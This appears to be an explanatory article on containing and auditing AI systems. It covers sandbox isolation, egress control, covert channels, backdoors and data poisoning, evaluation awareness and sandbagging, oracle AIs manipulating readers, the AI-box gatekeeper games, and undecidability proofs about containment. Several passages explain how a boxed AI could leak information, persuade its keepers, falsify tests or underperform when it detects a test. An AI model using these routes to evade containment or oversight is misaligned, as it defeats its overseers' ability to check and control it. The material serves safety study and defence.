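# Containing and auditing AI systems: boxing, sandboxing and finding hidden behaviour

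## What it means to contain an AI system and to audit it

Containment and auditing are two ways of dealing with a computer program that its operators have no good reason to trust. Containment, which earlier writers on advanced AI called "boxing", limits what the program can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. An audit looks for hidden behaviour, which is anything the program does or is disposed to do that ordinary testing does not show. Both practices developed in computer security, where people have long had to run code written by strangers. AI developers and government institutes now apply both to AI models, which can write and run code of their own.

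Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach, and auditing it means finding out what is in it. Both practices apply to any untrusted program, and how much is needed of each depends on the other. The less people understand a program, the more strongly it needs to be contained. A programmer can run a fifty-line script she wrote last week on a laptop full of private files, because she knows every line. She would run a stranger's unreadable program only on a spare machine with nothing on it, if at all.

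Nobody understands AI models as well as a programmer understands her own script, so much of their safety depends on containment. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report from Anthropic, compares containment with having a person approve each action. Users approved about 93% of the requests from Anthropic's coding tool, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they gave to each. Training and filters help by changing what a model tends to do, while a boundary in the surrounding system limits what it can do. Where that boundary is tight, Anthropic is willing to let the tool run unattended. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that more capable models need to be tested in more secure sandboxes.

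This exchange has limits. A completely sealed program is useless, because people must eventually read its output and act on it. Isolation also blocks monitoring from outside. Businesses asked Anthropic why their security-monitoring software could detect nothing inside one of its products, and the cause was the same isolation that contained the AI.

### Weights, agents and commands

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the units of an artificial neural network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training sets these weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on narrower data, or reward some outputs and penalise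 others, until tests show the behaviour they want. Anyone who holds the weights can open the file, but it contains no text that a programmer could read line by line, as they could with ordinary software.

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that runs some of its output as commands. The software returns the result of each command to the model as new text, and the model then writes the next command. These commands can run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. In UK AISI's toolkit, the model stays outside the sandbox and only its commands run inside.

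Containing an agent, then, mostly means containing its commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that sandboxing works only if all the relevant effects pass through the sandbox. If an agent's file operations run inside a sandbox but its e-mail tool runs outside, the sandbox doesn't limit what the agent can e-mail.

### The ladder of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much has to go wrong before a program escapes. The difference depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles every request a program makes to read a file, open a connection or start another program.

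A process sandbox provides the least isolation. The program runs directly on the host machine, and the kernel blocks certain requests according to a list of rules. A container isolates the program further. NIST, the US standards agency, describes containers in a draft guide as operating-system virtualisation combined with the packaging of application software. The program gets its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles its requests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug which affects one container affects all of them. Some operators insert a substitute kernel that answers most requests itself, but this slows the program down.

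A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, including the kernel. To reach the host, a program inside has to break through the simulation software, which can be small and offers less to attack. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a coding agent in such a machine can use the current project's files, a network connection within the policy in force, and whatever the user deliberately brings in. The host's other files, running programs and stored secrets stay out of reach.

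These types of isolation do not form a strict ranking. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that a container is weaker than a small virtual machine but declines to say that every process sandbox is weaker too. That comparison depends on the attacker being considered, and a good design can still be implemented badly.

The strictest form of containment is a disconnected network, whose machines have no link to anything outside. Cutting the link closes the obvious way out, but an agent can still learn from any information left inside. In an experiment close to this level of containment, UK AISI blocked an agent's access to all external networks, apart from internal relays to language models, and told it to explore its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it, mapped part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed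 a timeline of its research. This matters for auditing too, because an agent that can tell a testing institute is running it has a strong hint that it is being tested.

The ladder combines some controls that are better considered separately. Prasakis separates protecting the host from controlling what leaves the sandbox, and UK AISI adds the question of which tools a model may use. An agent in an excellent virtual machine with an open internet connection cannot read the host's private files, but it can send everything in its own workspace to a stranger. Egress control limits this through a rule, enforced outside the program, on what may leave the sandbox and where it may go, usually a list of allowed addresses. In *Sandbox network isolation*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, documents a setup that requires the exact name of every permitted host and keeps the credentials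 for calling the model out of the agent's environment. A list of addresses cannot stop a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of permitted requests.

### Where hidden behaviour comes from

Containment need not depend on why an agent misbehaves. The threat model in Prasakis treats the agent as hostile whether an attacker's text has misled it or it has made a mistake on its own. An auditor does need to consider the cause, because it determines what traces there are to find.

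The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "audit" to mean a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by contrast, defines an alignment audit as a systematic investigation into whether a model is pursuing hidden objectives, though the term usually covers other hidden behaviour too.

Someone may have planted the hidden behaviour. A person who controls a model's training can give it a backdoor, which means teaching it to act normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that since 2025 the mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has included checking adversaries' AI systems for backdoors.

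A model can also learn the behaviour from tampered data, when an outsider slips material into the text that honest developers train on. There is too much of this text for any team to read. According to the trade outlet Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a few hundred malicious documents can create a backdoor, and defending against them takes far more work than adding them.

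Hidden behaviour may also have arisen in training without anyone intending it. Training rewards outputs, and more than one disposition can produce the same outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new situations. Narrow fine-tuning can also have side effects. Help Net Security gives the example of a model that learned to give insecure coding advice.

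An auditor faces a different problem depending on how the hidden behaviour got into the model. If someone planted it, at least one person knows what it is. If someone tampered with the training data, the documents responsible are in the training set. A behaviour that arose without anyone intending it may have no person behind it, no trigger and no document that reveals it. In a study where Anthropic planted an objective in a model, a small part of the training data explained all of the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic warns that auditors cannot expect the same in real cases.

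### A program that changes on one date

Why not just test the thing thoroughly? Consider a payroll program with this rule in it:

```
if today is 14 March 2031:
    send 1% of every salary to account X
otherwise:
    pay every salary in full
```

Suppose the firm tests the program every working day from 2026 to 2030, and it passes all of the roughly 1,300 tests. The results are good evidence of how the program behaved on those days, but no evidence of how it will behave on 14 March 2031.

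A cleverer tester sets the clock to 3,000 dates drawn at random from a century of 36,525 days and checks the payroll on each. The chance that she misses the bad date every time is (1 − 1/36,525)^3,000, or about 92%. If every test passes, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about one date in a thousand (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of clean tests). That conclusion is correct, but the staff still lose 1% of their pay on a single morning.

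If the program waits only for a date, she could try all 36,525 values. If it also waits for one employee number out of 10,000, she faces 365 million combinations. A language model takes free text, which allows far more possible triggers. If the trigger is a phrase of ten word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 candidates. Hurel and colleagues list the limited number of inputs that evaluators can try as one of the critical shortfalls of testing from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers also typically cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system.

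The arithmetic also holds only if tests resemble use. A date is only one possible cue, and the hardest to deal with is whatever distinguishes a test from real work. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it will pass however many tests it detects, and the later passes add no evidence. A model that recognises a test can also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew comments from more than 100 conference participants, warns that evaluation awareness erodes trust in some assessments and calls the auditing field immature.

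The payroll case also shows how a box can hinder an audit. A sandbox with a fixed clock would keep the bad rule from running during a test, so the auditor would not see it. In daily service, a sandbox could prevent the program from copying the staff list to an outside address on the day the rule runs. It would do little about the salaries, because paying salaries is the program's job and the sandbox has to allow it.

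### Looking inside

Anyone who could read the payroll program would find the rule in seconds, so how much an auditor can see matters as much as how many tests she runs. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the weights and internal activity and fine-tune the model. They argue that deeper access should reduce false negatives, in which an evaluation misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

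*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. When auditors are looking for tampered data, this could matter more than access to the weights, since the evidence may be in the documents.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because it works whatever the model's inner design and yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper also claims that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. The payroll program is a counterexample to any broad reading of that claim. The results are sure to match only for the inputs tested, and only if nothing in the test revealed that it was a test.

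White-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find hidden behaviour either, because a trigger such as a particular date doesn't appear in a model's weights as a readable line of code. It also makes containment harder, since the weights can leak through any outside auditor who holds a copy. Hurel and colleagues find that security risk grows with each step up in access.

### What counts as evidence

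Some of the evidence on boxing an advanced AI consists of design arguments and role-play in which a person plays the AI. Such games can show that a human guard is persuadable, but they provide little evidence about any actual machine. A mathematical proof can cover every date at once, which no run of tests can do. Formal verification uses such a proof to establish that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. But the proofs concern idealised programs, perhaps with unlimited memory, or programs small enough for somebody to write down exactly what they should do. How well a proof applies to a real AI system depends on how far the system meets the proof's assumptions.

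Past cases of hidden functions in ordinary software involve real products and people with real motives. But people wrote that code in a form others could read, so success in finding hidden functions there may not carry over to a file of weights. The record also contains only the cases that somebody discovered.

In controlled experiments, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it. This gives the researchers ground truth, meaning they know what is in the model independently of the audit. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, or may leave different traces. The samples are also small. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of the four teams in its single experiment.

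Reports from systems in use cover the actual models in the conditions that matter, but they usually lack ground truth. If an audit of a released model finds nothing, the report will look the same whether there was nothing to find or the auditors missed it.

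## Proposals to box an advanced AI, and the role-played test of them

The literature on boxing starts from a problem with ordinary software. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own confidential data. The program might do its job badly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can use wrong outputs to claim his money back, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program.

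### Three kinds of leak

Suppose the service works out people's income tax. It could save each customer's salary in a file that its owner opens later, which Lampson called a storage channel. The service could also use the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. If the price can fall anywhere from £10.00 to £10.99, the pence can take 100 values, enough to tell the owner which of 100 salary bands the customer is in. The bill is a legitimate channel, because it is meant to carry information, though not the customer's salary. The service could also work the machine harder at some moments than at others while another of the owner's programs observes how the machine performs. This is a covert channel, because the machine's workload isn't meant to carry information at all. It may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the workload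 has any effect on what the other program observes.

Two rules together prevent all of this. The service must keep no memory between calls, and it must never call another program. Lampson called the second rule total isolation and dismissed it as impractical because it forbids even requests to the operating system. His workable version lets the service call other programs if each is either confined in the same way or trusted by the customer. The operating system must be trustworthy and must close the storage channels itself.

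Lampson proposed masking the bill and the workload, which means the customer determines their contents in advance. The customer can compute the price from published terms before running the service. The operating system can slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until its workload matches what the customer specified. This may be inefficient, so a customer who can accept a small leak may prefer to cap the capacity of the covert channels. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

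His customer asked what tax he owes, and the answer itself does him no harm. An advanced AI's answer could harm the person who reads it, because the AI might use it to manipulate her. Masking doesn't help either, because if the reader fixed the answer in advance, she would learn nothing from it.

### An AI that only answers questions

The philosopher David Chalmers described an extreme form of box in a 2009 talk on the "singularity", the supposed point at which self-improving machines leave human intelligence far behind. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he wanted developers to create advanced AI inside simulated worlds, with no input from outside and no hurry. He also ruled out "red pills", named after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is a simulation. The following year, Chalmers wrote that a truly leakproof version was impossible,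 or at least pointless, because a simulated mind is of no use to people who can't observe it, and observing it already lets information out.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated this as a security problem. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an "AI confinement problem" modelled on Lampson's and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. It included a way of communicating meant to exclude hidden messages, a ranking of types of communication by how much information they share, and the idea of "safe questions".

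Other writers kept the AI in our world but restricted it to talking. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) argue in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that answering questions can be dangerous because most oracle designs give the AI an incentive to manipulate people through the content of its answers. For example, an oracle that is rewarded whenever its prediction comes true might be asked whether a certain bank will fail next month. If it says yes and the news gets out, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The oracle would then be rewarded for predicting a failure that its own answer caused.

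### Usefulness and isolation

A boxed AI's answer is useful only if it can change what the reader does by telling her something the AI worked out and she didn't know. The AI can therefore affect the world through her, however well its computer is isolated. If its aims differ from hers, it can gain some influence over her actions by choosing which answer to give, and often she can't tell from the answer that anything is wrong. A box that let nothing out would prevent this, but it would also remove the reason for building the AI.

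Most of the proposals therefore try to remove most of the AI's influence while keeping some of its usefulness. The simplest is to restrict its output to a few bits. Twenty yes/no answers can form about a million (2^20) different messages, which is enough to pick one compound out of a million for a laboratory to test, but too little to make an argument. The AI also can't explain its choice or supply a design. Even a single bit can do harm if it is a false "yes" to "Is this reactor safe to start?" And ten bits a day adds up to 36,500 bits over ten years, or about 4,500 characters of text in ordinary computer encoding.

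Another option is to fix the questions in advance and allow only those where a wrong answer would do little harm or be easy to detect. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them together. But people mostly want an advanced AI for questions that lack such a check, such as which economic policy to adopt.

Operators can limit the slow accumulation of bits by resetting the AI to the same starting state after every question, so that it can't plan a message that runs over several days. This is Lampson's rule against memory. It makes long projects difficult, because the AI has to begin each step from nothing. If the operators get round this by feeding earlier answers back in, those answers serve as a memory.

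Operators could also put several AIs in separate boxes, ask them all the same question and compare their answers. If the answers differed, at least one would be wrong, but operators could conclude much less from agreement. This is particularly true of copies of one system, which might share a mistake or work out independently which false answer the others would give. Each extra copy also costs money to run.

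Armstrong and O'Rorke have a more ingenious reply, which changes what the oracle gains from being read. Armstrong's summary, *Oracle paper*, compares the task to one in cryptography, where a user wants her oracle's answer without letting key information reach an eavesdropper. One of their two designs limits how much the oracle can transmit. The other is the counterfactual oracle. With some probability *p*, a machine seals the answer so that nobody reads it, and later scores it against what really happened. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets a constant reward *c* whatever it wrote. For an answer *a*, its expected reward is

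*p* × (expected score of *a* when nobody reads it) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Only the first term depends on *a*, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader. In the bank example, its best answer is an honest estimate of whether the bank would fail if nobody heard the forecast, which is roughly what a regulator wants to know. The method works only for questions a machine can mark afterwards without anyone having read the answer. It also requires that the oracle pursue this reward and have no other aim. An auditor would have to establish that separately, because boxing the oracle doesn't show what it is pursuing.

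### The container as a place for testing

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expanded a shorter 2016 paper and gave the box a more modest purpose. They focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people at most intellectual tasks. Somebody has to test such a system before anyone knows whether it is safe, and an unsafe one might falsify its own tests. They therefore wanted a container that would prevent the AI from falsifying the tests as well as from escaping. They considered disconnecting the computer from the internet insufficient because it doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering.

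They divided the work into seven parts. Developers need a model of the threat, a decision about how much convenience to give up for security, and mechanisms to isolate the AI. They also need to control sensitive information, such as facts about the researchers or manuals for the AI's hardware, and to allow for human error and gullibility. The last two parts are tripwires, which shut the AI down if it does something suspicious, and graceful degradation, so that one broken layer doesn't make the others fail.

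On the question of convenience, Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into three grades according to what researchers would put up with.

| Grade | Examples | Burden on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Small enough for teams that don't expect to produce an AGI |
| Medium | Keeping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs; live outside supervision, tested with drills; special hardware | Modest, with costs of the same order of magnitude as before |
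| Heavy | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order; running the AI in encrypted form throughout; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | So great that a team using it would fall behind its competitors |

The sandboxes and virtual machines that AI developers now use for their agents mostly belong in the light grade. Babcock and colleagues thought this grade unlikely to hold a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, though it might hold something weaker. They checked public records of software flaws and reported that every major isolation product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years. AI work also depends on graphics processors, whose control software is complicated and needs privileged access to the hardware, which makes isolation harder.

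In ordinary security, defenders assume that an attacker can study their system. Researchers who box an AI control everything it learns from, so hiding the details of the box is more feasible. But limiting what the AI knows conflicts with another aim of safety research, teaching an AI what people value, because an AI that knows what people want also knows a good deal about how to manipulate them.

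These proposals remained plans. Babcock and colleagues wrote that essentially no work had gone into stopping an AGI from tampering with data or hacking its way onto the internet. A critical review the following year, *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), still described the concepts as too undeveloped for practical use.

### Playing the AI

Under every proposal that lets a boxed AI give answers, the person who reads them might do what the AI wants. The best-known attempt to test this is a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised in 2002 in response to people who said that no AI could ever talk them into releasing it. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small agreed sum.

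Yudkowsky played the AI both times that year, against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and against David McFadzean in July for $20. The players agreed beforehand only on the secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules after the second game, and says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games. The rules forbid the AI player to offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may answer with logic, nonsense or flat refusal, and may break character. If the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has produced, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result.

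Yudkowsky won. In a later essay, *shut up and do the impossible*, he says of the $20 bet that he "won that one too". By his own account, he then played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. Nobody outside the games knows what he said, because neither side may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. He defends the secrecy by arguing that readers who saw the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them.

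Other people's results are mixed. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the gatekeeper, keeping the AI in, and one as the AI. Tuxedage also found the original rules lacking and wrote an altered set. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a loss for the gatekeeper. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A reader replied that a gatekeeper could commit to the same polite refusal every time, in which case "it's basically being bored for two hours".

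The games do refute one claim, that nothing typed on a screen could make a particular player open the box. A player who says this and opens the box two hours later was wrong about himself. Yudkowsky set out to test this claim, and for that purpose it made sense to play only against people who favoured boxing and couldn't imagine losing. If a human playing the AI can persuade them to open the box, a more persuasive AI presumably can too.

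These results give almost no information about how often gatekeepers in general would give way. Even if Yudkowsky had drawn his opponents at random, which he certainly had not, three releases in five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The later players were self-selected, and people with a surprising result have more reason to write it up. Without transcripts, no outsider can check whether the players kept to the rules or why a gatekeeper gave in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Babcock and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the experiment "found that human factors make containing an AI difficult". Two unrecorded conversations, with stakes of $10 and $20, can't support that claim. Later in the same paper, they more fairly describe such studies as informal.

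It is also unclear whether an AI would find it harder to get out of the box in the game or in reality. In *ai box role plays*, one commenter argues that a real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade because his decision would matter. Another replies that a real gatekeeper would have to care about the consequences of keeping the box shut, while a player who only wants to win can ignore them. A real AI would also have far longer than two hours, and it could try to trick its keeper into an accidental release, which doesn't count in the game. But the game's rules give one person the sole power to open the box and forbid him to consult his friends or take a week to think, whereas a laboratory could require several people to approve a release. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

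Users of Anthropic's coding tool approved most of its requests and paid less attention to them over time, which is probably more useful evidence about human gatekeepers than the role-played test. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate isn't a failure rate. But the users were doing real work, and their inattention suggests that an AI might get past its keeper without having to persuade anybody.

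### How much the proposers expect of a box

The people who designed these boxes didn't expect them to last. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it as a tool for developing AIs with better safety properties, including corrigibility, meaning that the AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. They think an AI that had such properties and had also learned human values would not need a box, but experience with software suggests that developers won't get it right at the first attempt. Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm. His later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) described it as generally agreed that such methods are at best temporary for a superintelligence.

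If a box is only temporary, it makes sense to combine it with other safeguards. Barrett and Baum (2016) illustrate this in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* with a fault tree, a kind of diagram engineers use for nuclear plants. In their model, catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them is enough to prevent it. The conditions include the failure of containment and the failure of human attempts to give the AI safe goals. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain.

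An extra layer of containment adds less protection if it tends to fail along with the others. Suppose there are three layers and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand. If a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, defeats all of them, the chance is closer to one in ten. Babcock and colleagues ask for dissimilar mechanisms for this sort of reason. They also ask for alarms that give people a chance to shut the AI down while it is still working on the next layer.

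Some writers doubt that even this much is worth having. Babcock and colleagues quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control", and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Alfonseca et al., in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argue from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible in principle. The objection from competition seems more pressing. Defenders of boxing themselves say that the strongest boxes cost so much that a developer in a race is unlikely to use one. Goertzel and Pitt even argued in 2012 that connecting an AI to the world could increase safety under some circumstances. Barrett and Baum, who cite them, don't rule this out and note that confinement "does not necessarily increase safety".

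## Proofs that no program can check all programs for harm

Most objections to boxing are practical, but Alfonseca et al. base theirs on a theorem that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it will hurt anyone. The proof follows in a few lines from a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. It is much less clear that containment needs such a program.

### The halting problem

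Some programs eventually finish, or halt, while others run for ever. It is often easy to tell which a program will do. A program that adds two numbers halts, and one that counts upwards with no stopping rule doesn't. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. Running the program may not settle the question, because a program still going after ten years might halt the next day or never.

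The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that this is impossible.

Suppose someone claims to have written such a checker. A sceptic can use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the prediction is that the program would halt, and halts if the prediction is that it would not. When the sceptic gives Contrary its own text, the prediction is about Contrary itself, and Contrary does the opposite, so the checker is wrong whichever prediction it makes.

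### From halting to harm

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. His theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has such a property. For example, a computer can check whether a program is under 100 lines long, which depends only on the text, but it can't check in every case whether a program will ever send out a firm's staff list.

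To see why, suppose a security company sells a perfect leak-checker. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the program would send the staff list to an outside address. Now take any program M and any input x, and put them into this two-line program:

```
run M on x, with no access to files or networks
send the staff list to an outside address
```

If M halts on x, the computer reaches the second line and sends out the list, so the checker must answer "harmful". If M never halts, the computer never reaches the second line, so the checker must answer "harmless". The company could therefore use the checker to solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any M halts on any x. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the perfect leak-checker can't exist.

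M has to run without access to anything, because otherwise M itself might send the list, and the answer "harmful" would no longer show that M had halted. Any checker that is a program will get some programs wrong or never finish checking them, whether it reads the code, runs a simulation or is an AI far cleverer than M. If M is the search through the even numbers, the checker would have to solve a problem in number theory that has been open for nearly three centuries to determine whether the staff list would be sent.

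### Computer viruses

Cohen (1987) applied this kind of argument to computer security in *Computer Viruses*. By his definition, a virus is a program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, which may differ from the original. He concluded that no program can reliably identify viruses in general, either by examining code before it runs or by observing it as it runs.

*Cure of Computer Viruses* presents the argument as a fragment of code. It is Turing's halting argument with infection in place of halting. Given any supposedly perfect virus detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the detector classes it as safe. The detector is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if it is classed as a virus and infects other programs if it is classed as safe.

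Since nobody could detect all viruses, Cohen looked for protection that didn't depend on detection. A virus can spread if users share information, the recipients can pass it on, and their computers can run it as a program. Without sharing, a virus can't leave the part of the system where it started. Leaving aside covert channels, Cohen called isolation the only provably safe policy at the time. But he also called it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from the work of others, and the designers of AI boxes faced much the same difficulty.

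Other computer scientists proposed different goals. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replaced virus detection with a form of risk assessment that a program can carry out correctly for a large class of program behaviours. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepted that the general problem has no solution and recommended aiming for methods that work well in practice. Antivirus software is useful by that standard, even though it misses some viruses and flags some harmless programs.

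### "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained"

Alfonseca et al. published their argument as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to the result. Their function Harm(R, D) is true if running R on D would harm humans, and false otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm is true and allows it otherwise. They prove that Harm is undecidable, meaning that no program computes it correctly for every R and D. The proof is the staff-list argument with "harm humans" as the second line.

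To apply this theorem about all programs to a single program, the superintelligence R, Alfonseca et al. assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and that D includes every input such a machine could take. They also assume that R's programming language contains an operation that harms humans. Checking R would then require accounting for every program R might run, and Alfonseca et al. conclude as a corollary that the containment problem is "incomputable".

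The theorem is correct, but the corollary needs a stronger assumption than this one. Suppose R runs whatever program it finds in D in a simulator that can't call the harmful operation, displays the result and does nothing else. This R meets the assumption, since it can run any program and its language contains a harmful operation, which it never uses. If displaying results hurts nobody, Harm(R, D) is false for every D, and a checker that always answers "false" is always right about R. The halting problem prevents such a check only if whether R does harm can depend on the outcome of an arbitrary program.

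Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a related objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They noted that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers want to know about particular programs, which they can write to be easier to predict. The researchers added that developers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

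That last suggestion looks less realistic now than it did in 2021, because developers let coding agents run almost any program their models write. Alfonseca et al. anticipated current products better than their critics did here. But CSER's reply about people still holds. Alfonseca et al. quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. He could work through any program by hand, but that doesn't mean nobody can ever know what he will do.

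### Proofs, false alarms and locked rooms

The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, which is what formal verification tries to provide. Alfonseca et al. reject this approach because the available techniques work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, while people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but their objection rests on a judgement about how widely those techniques will apply, not on the theorem.

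An example from Alfonseca et al. shows that a particular case can be solved even when the general problem can't. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, started on a blank tape, leaves as many marks as any halting machine with the same number of internal states. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca et al. wrote, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. Solving the problem for larger machines will require new ideas.

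A checker can also be useful if it makes only one kind of mistake. Suppose a firm blocks every program that contains any instruction for sending data. If programs have no other way to send data, this check stops every leak, but it also blocks many harmless programs. The check doesn't require running the program, although Alfonseca et al. claim that a harm-checker must simulate the program it is checking. It also flags Cohen's contradictory virus, which then infects nothing and so counts as one more false alarm.

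The journal version allows for imperfect checkers. Unlike the preprint, it gives the best case as "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". It also narrows what it calls impossible from "such containment" to "total containment". However, a low average error rate offers little protection against someone who deliberately looks for programs that the checker gets wrong. Against such an opponent, it matters a great deal whether the errors are false alarms or missed attacks.

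A box can contain a program without predicting what it will do. If a computer has no connection to the outside, the staff list stays on it whether or not M halts. Alfonseca et al. reach a different conclusion because they call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box fails this test because it also prevents harmless actions, but it may still contain the machine in the usual sense of limiting what a system can reach.

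Their proof itself assumes that running M can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. In practice, isolation can fail through software flaws or covert channels, but the halting problem doesn't imply that it must.

The theorem matters when the AI writes software for people to use outside the box, because they then have to check that software for harm, and no checker can be right about every program. If the AI produces only text, people have a finite piece of writing to judge, though it may still manipulate them.

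### Finite machines

No real computer has a Turing machine's unlimited memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that an ordinary neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of computation on each input. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. Given a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable, a checker could run the network on every input and have the judge mark every output. Whether such a network ever produces an unacceptable output is therefore decidable.

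Carrying out the check quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Ten characters of text take up 80 bits in ordinary computer encoding, which allows 2^80, or about 10^24, different inputs. A million computers, each checking a billion inputs a second, would need 38 years to check them all. An eleventh character would raise this to almost 10,000 years, and a twelfth to 2.5 million. Melo and colleagues suggest that a number like 2^80 might be tractable, and contrast it with 2^1,000,000, which has over 300,000 digits. A million bits is about 125,000 characters, and many current models accept more than that at once.

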